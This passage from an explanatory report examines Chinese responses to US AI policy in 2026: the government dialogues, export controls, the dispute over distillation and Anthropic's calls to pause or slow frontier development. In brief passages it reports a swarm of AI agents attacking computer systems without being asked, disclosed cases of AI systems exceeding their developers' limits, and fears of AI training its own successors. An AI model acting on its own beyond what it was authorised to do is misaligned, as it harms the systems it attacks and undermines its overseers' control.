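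The more immediate problem for the UN plan is US opposition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Donald Trump rejected global rules, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. By Sun's reasoning, a framework cannot work if the United States refuses to join it.

Xue had told the *People's Daily* in July that there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present, and that this made China's leadership more important. He was much more hopeful about joint work when he spoke to Sanders. The Party newspaper's interviewer had invited him to praise the Party's concern for humanity, and Sanders had asked him to join a panel on international cooperation, so neither statement is a reliable guide to how much he expects from the Americans.

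### Is China racing too?

Qi Haotian of Peking University, a collaborator of these scholars, provides some of the best evidence against their view. Qi writes in the CISS collection that neither country is willing, or likely, to appear weak in military AI. Each new deployment pressures the other side to spend as much or more, and both could "win the race but lose security". Qi notes that Xi has called for the armed forces to adopt AI faster as they aim to become a world-class military by mid-century.

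Qi admits that there is a military race and thinks it is worse than a security dilemma, in which two states arm only to protect themselves but still frighten each other. In Qi's view, both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. This weakens Xiao's argument that the race framing makes defensive measures look offensive. If some of the measures really are offensive, better language and more contact will remove only part of the mistrust.

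Qi also accepts Aschenbrenner's point that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and adds that the weaker side might then feel it had to use its nuclear forces or lose them. Qi calls for pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to get far ahead in AI.

The evidence is more mixed in civilian AI. Brookings names the business leaders Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI. They matter because their companies make some of China's best and most widely used models. Chinese labs in general are also hurrying to build world-class models, whatever they call the goal.

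State media reject the idea of an AI race when they criticise Washington, but readily report that China is doing well in it. Asia Times (2026) found that in July Chinese state outlets and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The scholars do something similar in milder terms. Xiao calls China a "rising global AI leader" in the column, and Xue ended his speech by describing what would give a country a real advantage in a "long-term competition".

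China is clearly competing in military AI and for users and influence abroad, but this is far from the all-out national effort to reach AGI first that Aschenbrenner expects. Although Liang and Wu show that some Chinese companies want AGI, a company's ambition is weak evidence of a government programme.

### What the government talks have produced

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The two governments had held no such talks since they met in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao called that gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Researchers at Fudan University noticed that trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues, and predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade. The setting, at least, matched their prediction, as China's commerce ministry announced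 on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments also agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official statements that use different names for the talks: "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese statement and "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House's. Trump dislikes the word AI and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are limited to superintelligence in the usual sense.

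The agenda resembles what Xiao recommended before Trump's trip to Beijing. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and confirmed plans for direct alerts about serious incidents. It would be hard to show that the agenda came from Xiao or her Track II colleagues, since many Western experts had asked for the same things.

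Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent was more definite, saying the leaders agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but he mentioned no way of checking that either side complies. It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place separately from the summit.

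Bessent added that American labs had to keep their lead and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Xiao had asked for this separation between managing risks and competing over capabilities. She also expected the race framing to make cooperation politically difficult, but an administration that constantly talks about winning has now made at least two commitments with China. Those commitments still have so little substance that she could reasonably argue the framing is holding the talks back.

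The incident channel is the most practical of them, but it also lacks detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the summit that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In the more developed design in Qi's essay, officials would use the channel only to establish whether an incident is real or faked and whether it is spreading, and would leave blame for later. Each alert would give the time of the incident, the sector affected, the steps taken to contain it, any signs of fakery and how confident the sender is about the cause.

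## How do Chinese commentators answer export controls and the case for a democratic lead?

Cai Cuihong of Fudan's CGAIG expects American pressure to hurt Chinese AI at first, and she isn't sure it will help later. She gave her reasons in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, an August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, a Shanghai news and commentary site.

### Three stages of American pressure

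Cai divides US policy into three stages. The first Trump administration began to treat technological competition with China as a security matter. It restricted particular companies and deals, most famously by putting Huawei on the Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The Biden administration restricted the inputs that determine how good Chinese AI can become, first with the chip controls of October 2022 and from 2024 with limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Officials called this a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict rules for a few technologies, but Cai observes that the rules kept expanding to cover more. Trump's second administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards, and relies more on executive discretion and deal-making.

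The US has since loosened some controls and tightened others. In January 2026 it was easing its ban to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which Amodei called "crazy" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all non-Americans, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). By August, Cai says, Washington was also discussing limits on Chinese models, such as stopping American firms from hosting them.

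Cai denies that Trump has relaxed the competition. The H200 decision fits her third stage if it is meant to keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips, as Nvidia recommends. But it also loosens the input controls that define her second stage.

She expects further pressure to raise Chinese companies' costs in the short term and push them towards domestic substitutes in the medium term. In the long term it might reshape the industry, and China's capabilities could jump only after that process. She warns that this gain is "not automatic". If companies duplicate one another's projects or settle for poor substitutes, the pressure may make the gap harder to close. China is short of advanced chip production, memory and software for its own chips. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, though that figure leaves out Chinese state money.

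Cai therefore accepts that the controls could work. State media are more confident that they will fail. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told Chen of Global Times that the US would not constrain China's progress in AI. *2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published in May, says that the Chinese who call the controls futile seem to be mostly officials and state media, and the small sample here supports that.

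But Cai also thinks the controls have already failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier. She cites Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. K3 came close to the best American models in the summer of 2026, although its developers admit that it still trails them. Anthropic had attributed earlier Chinese successes to labs smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and copying American models. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

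If Anthropic's explanation also holds for K3, the controls have gaps that Washington could try to close. If Moonshot's engineers made up for missing chips with better methods, closing those gaps would achieve less. Cai doesn't discuss which chips Moonshot used.

Cai thinks Washington's biggest fear about banning Chinese models is that Chinese companies, which now try to catch up with closed American models, might instead build a worldwide following for open ones. Price and easy access could then matter more than a small lead in quality. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, but Moonshot published K3 a few months later, which supports Cai's view.

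### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In an April 2026 column, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao presents the dispute over it as securitisation, the treatment of a commercial or scientific matter as one of national security. She writes that distillation is a common way to make smaller, cheaper models, that its legal status is unclear, and that American firms have used similar methods on one another. Once officials call it a security threat, she argues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can keep out rivals, and developing countries have to accept the rules of whichever company's system they join.

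Xiao defends the technique, but Anthropic also objects to how Chinese labs obtain the outputs. Anthropic's *2028* alleges that they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round access limits and then harvest the models' answers. Using fraudulent accounts is a separate issue from using a common training method, and Xiao doesn't say whether the labs used them. Anthropic partly agrees with her about the law, since it asks Congress to make clear that these "distillation attacks" are illegal.

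The dispute had escalated on 23 February, when Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of industrial-scale distillation. On the same day, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude. The company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and within days Trump barred it from federal contracts. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* translates Chinese comments on both disputes. Many of the commenters enjoy the irony that Washington was now treating the most anti-China AI company like Huawei.

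Many outlets called Anthropic a thief crying "thief", because it had trained its own models on internet data taken without permission. They have a point about hypocrisy, as Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. But this does not answer Anthropic's accusation against the Chinese labs, because both sides could have taken things they shouldn't have.

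The technology site 36Kr suspected that Anthropic was using fear of China to win its contract dispute. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but Anthropic had made the same case about China before the dispute became public. In December, Chhabra (2025) testified for the company in the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China's ruling party close the gap.

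Anthropic claimed that it could trace queries to individual researchers at Chinese labs. A columnist for Guancha argued that if a company can watch its users this closely, closed models offer no privacy, and that Anthropic had accidentally advertised open-source AI. Open models do protect people who run them on their own computers from this monitoring, but not people who use them through the developer's online service.

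Xinzhi Observatory, another Guancha column, read Amodei's motives more charitably. The writer thought Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands, which would explain why Anthropic opposed the Chinese labs and the Pentagon in the same week. This explains Anthropic's conduct in February better than 36Kr's theory, since a company that mainly wanted the contract would probably have given in to the Pentagon. It fits *2028* less well, because Anthropic says there that the outcome depends partly on where the most capable systems are built first, and counts a lead by the Chinese Communist Party among the greatest threats.

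### The case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

In *2028*, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lead China by 12 to 24 months in 2028, when it expects AI to transform economies and armies. It asks Washington to close gaps in chip controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. Like Aschenbrenner, it fears that AI would free dictators from relying on human enforcers, and that a close race would leave too little time for safety. It thinks talks with China would go best if the US were far ahead. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, but also calls the competition "in large part a race for compute".

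*Science and Technology Daily* replied twice. Tang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, said in three sentences that "true high-tech enterprises despise" the suppression of foreign competitors. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a longer reply by staff reporters, accused Anthropic of trying to make Chinese models look derivative, weaken its rivals and win sales abroad. It reported that Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, and advised the company to cut its prices.

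The reporters set aside "the merits of these proposals", so they don't say whether Chinese labs depend on American chips or whether the Party would use AI as Anthropic fears. The American scholar Jeffrey Ding does challenge Anthropic's argument in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that AI will spread much more slowly than Anthropic's paper assumes and that tighter chip controls will undermine the safety cooperation the company says it wants.

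### From a pause to a slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", because it worried that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. It proposed that leading labs in several countries stop together, provided each could check on the others.

Yao Xu and four colleagues at CGAIG were unconvinced. They noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before the proposal and released two powerful models five days after it. They also found it telling that Amodei never signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He has since said he didn't sign because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Many of the CGAIG team's objections come from Americans, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had called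 Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said that AI was now speeding up its own development, and cited a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He wants AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

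Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's essay also calls on Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Amodei warns that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, as quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

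The Chinese government responded two days later. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI. A Global Times editorial dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

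Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy, although Trump dismissed the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times article by the reporter Qi (2026) published on 16 September, presented both positions as containment, meaning US efforts to hold back China's development. The experts it quoted said that Amodei's support for a slowdown and US officials' opposition to one had the same motive.

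Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, answered more directly. He told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that regulators should try to make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the *South China Morning Post*). Gao opposes a slowdown no matter who proposes it, so Zeng Yi, who wants a halt to superintelligence, would presumably disagree with him.

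### Does a commercial motive matter?

Most of these replies make one or more of three charges: that the American companies want to protect their profits, that the US wants hegemony, and that nobody could verify a slowdown.

The first charge is partly true. Chip controls hurt Anthropic's competitors, cheap Chinese models threaten its prices, and a reputation for safety probably helps it attract investors. But some of its decisions were expensive. It restricted Chinese-controlled companies' use of its models in 2025, and it said the Pentagon's retaliation would cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

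The risk could still be real even if the motive is suspect. Outside evaluators can investigate whether AI agents attack systems without orders, as METR did with the incident Amodei cites. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, alleges "an ulterior motive" but concedes that there are "legitimate safety concerns". Chen also lists safety failures that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed, and treats them as signs that AI systems were exceeding their developers' limits.

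The companies' motive is a better reason to doubt their promises. Ma told Qi that American firms "all want others to slow down while they keep running". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that outside evaluators had begun work with Anthropic. He also proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, and said the company had taken first steps towards following his proposed rules voluntarily. If the evaluators are free to publish their findings, they could show whether Ma was right.

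### Is it hegemony?

Amodei and Anthropic openly want the United States to stay ahead, so the charge of hegemony is fair on that point. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. The two aims are compatible in principle, since Cold War arms control treaties coexisted with Western limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But China has little reason to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind.

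In the American analysis *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also predicts that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. He concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. He shares part of Xiang's diagnosis but recommends more pressure.

State media weaken their charge of containment by treating both American calls to slow AI down and American calls to speed it up as proof. Almost nothing an American says about AI could then count against the charge. State media also leave out Anthropic's main argument, which is about repression, a subject Chinese newspapers could hardly discuss freely.

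The Pentagon dispute gives critics better evidence, because a democratic government demanded powers that Anthropic considered dangerous. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher quoted by Stan, argues that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" that the state is likely to want to control. But Anthropic could refuse and take the government to court, and hundreds of its competitors' employees signed a letter supporting it. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies must hand over user data whenever the government asks.

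Yao's team at CGAIG adds that Anthropic's limits on military use mainly protect Americans. This is true of the ban on mass domestic surveillance, which does not cover foreign intelligence work. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the US National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model, including for offensive cyber operations. The criticism is less true of the ban on fully autonomous weapons, since most of the people killed by such weapons would probably be abroad. But foreigners have a reason to distrust a democratic lead if it protects the leading country's citizens better than it protects everyone else, even if they accept everything Anthropic says about the Party.

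### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

The objection about verification doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Yao and colleagues argue that inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre. No independent body exists to check, and more AI work is moving onto classified military networks. Models also change within months or weeks, so several generations could appear during negotiations. Anthropic itself admits that verification would be harder than for nuclear weapons.

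CGAIG's researchers overstate their case when they say no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups that work on AI. Most of these cannot afford to train the most advanced models, and Anthropic's proposal covers only the leading labs. Cai, the centre's own deputy director, says chips and computing power remain scarce, and inspectors can count large clusters of chips more easily than they can detect a better algorithm.

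Amodei's evaluators would solve part of the problem inside democracies. For evaluations to cover China too, Beijing would have to let inspectors into DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Washington would probably have to give China similar access to American labs. Neither government seems close to accepting this, especially while the US treats Chinese access to its models as a security threat.

Chinese proposals for cooperation would also be hard to verify. Cai suggests that the two countries agree not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids and nuclear facilities, and notify each other of serious AI accidents. But a government could hide an accident, or attack a power grid and blame criminals. Xiao's proposed exchanges on safety testing would need less checking, because each side could use what it learned even if the other held something back. Zeng's proposed halt to superintelligence would need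 at least as much inspection as Anthropic's pause.
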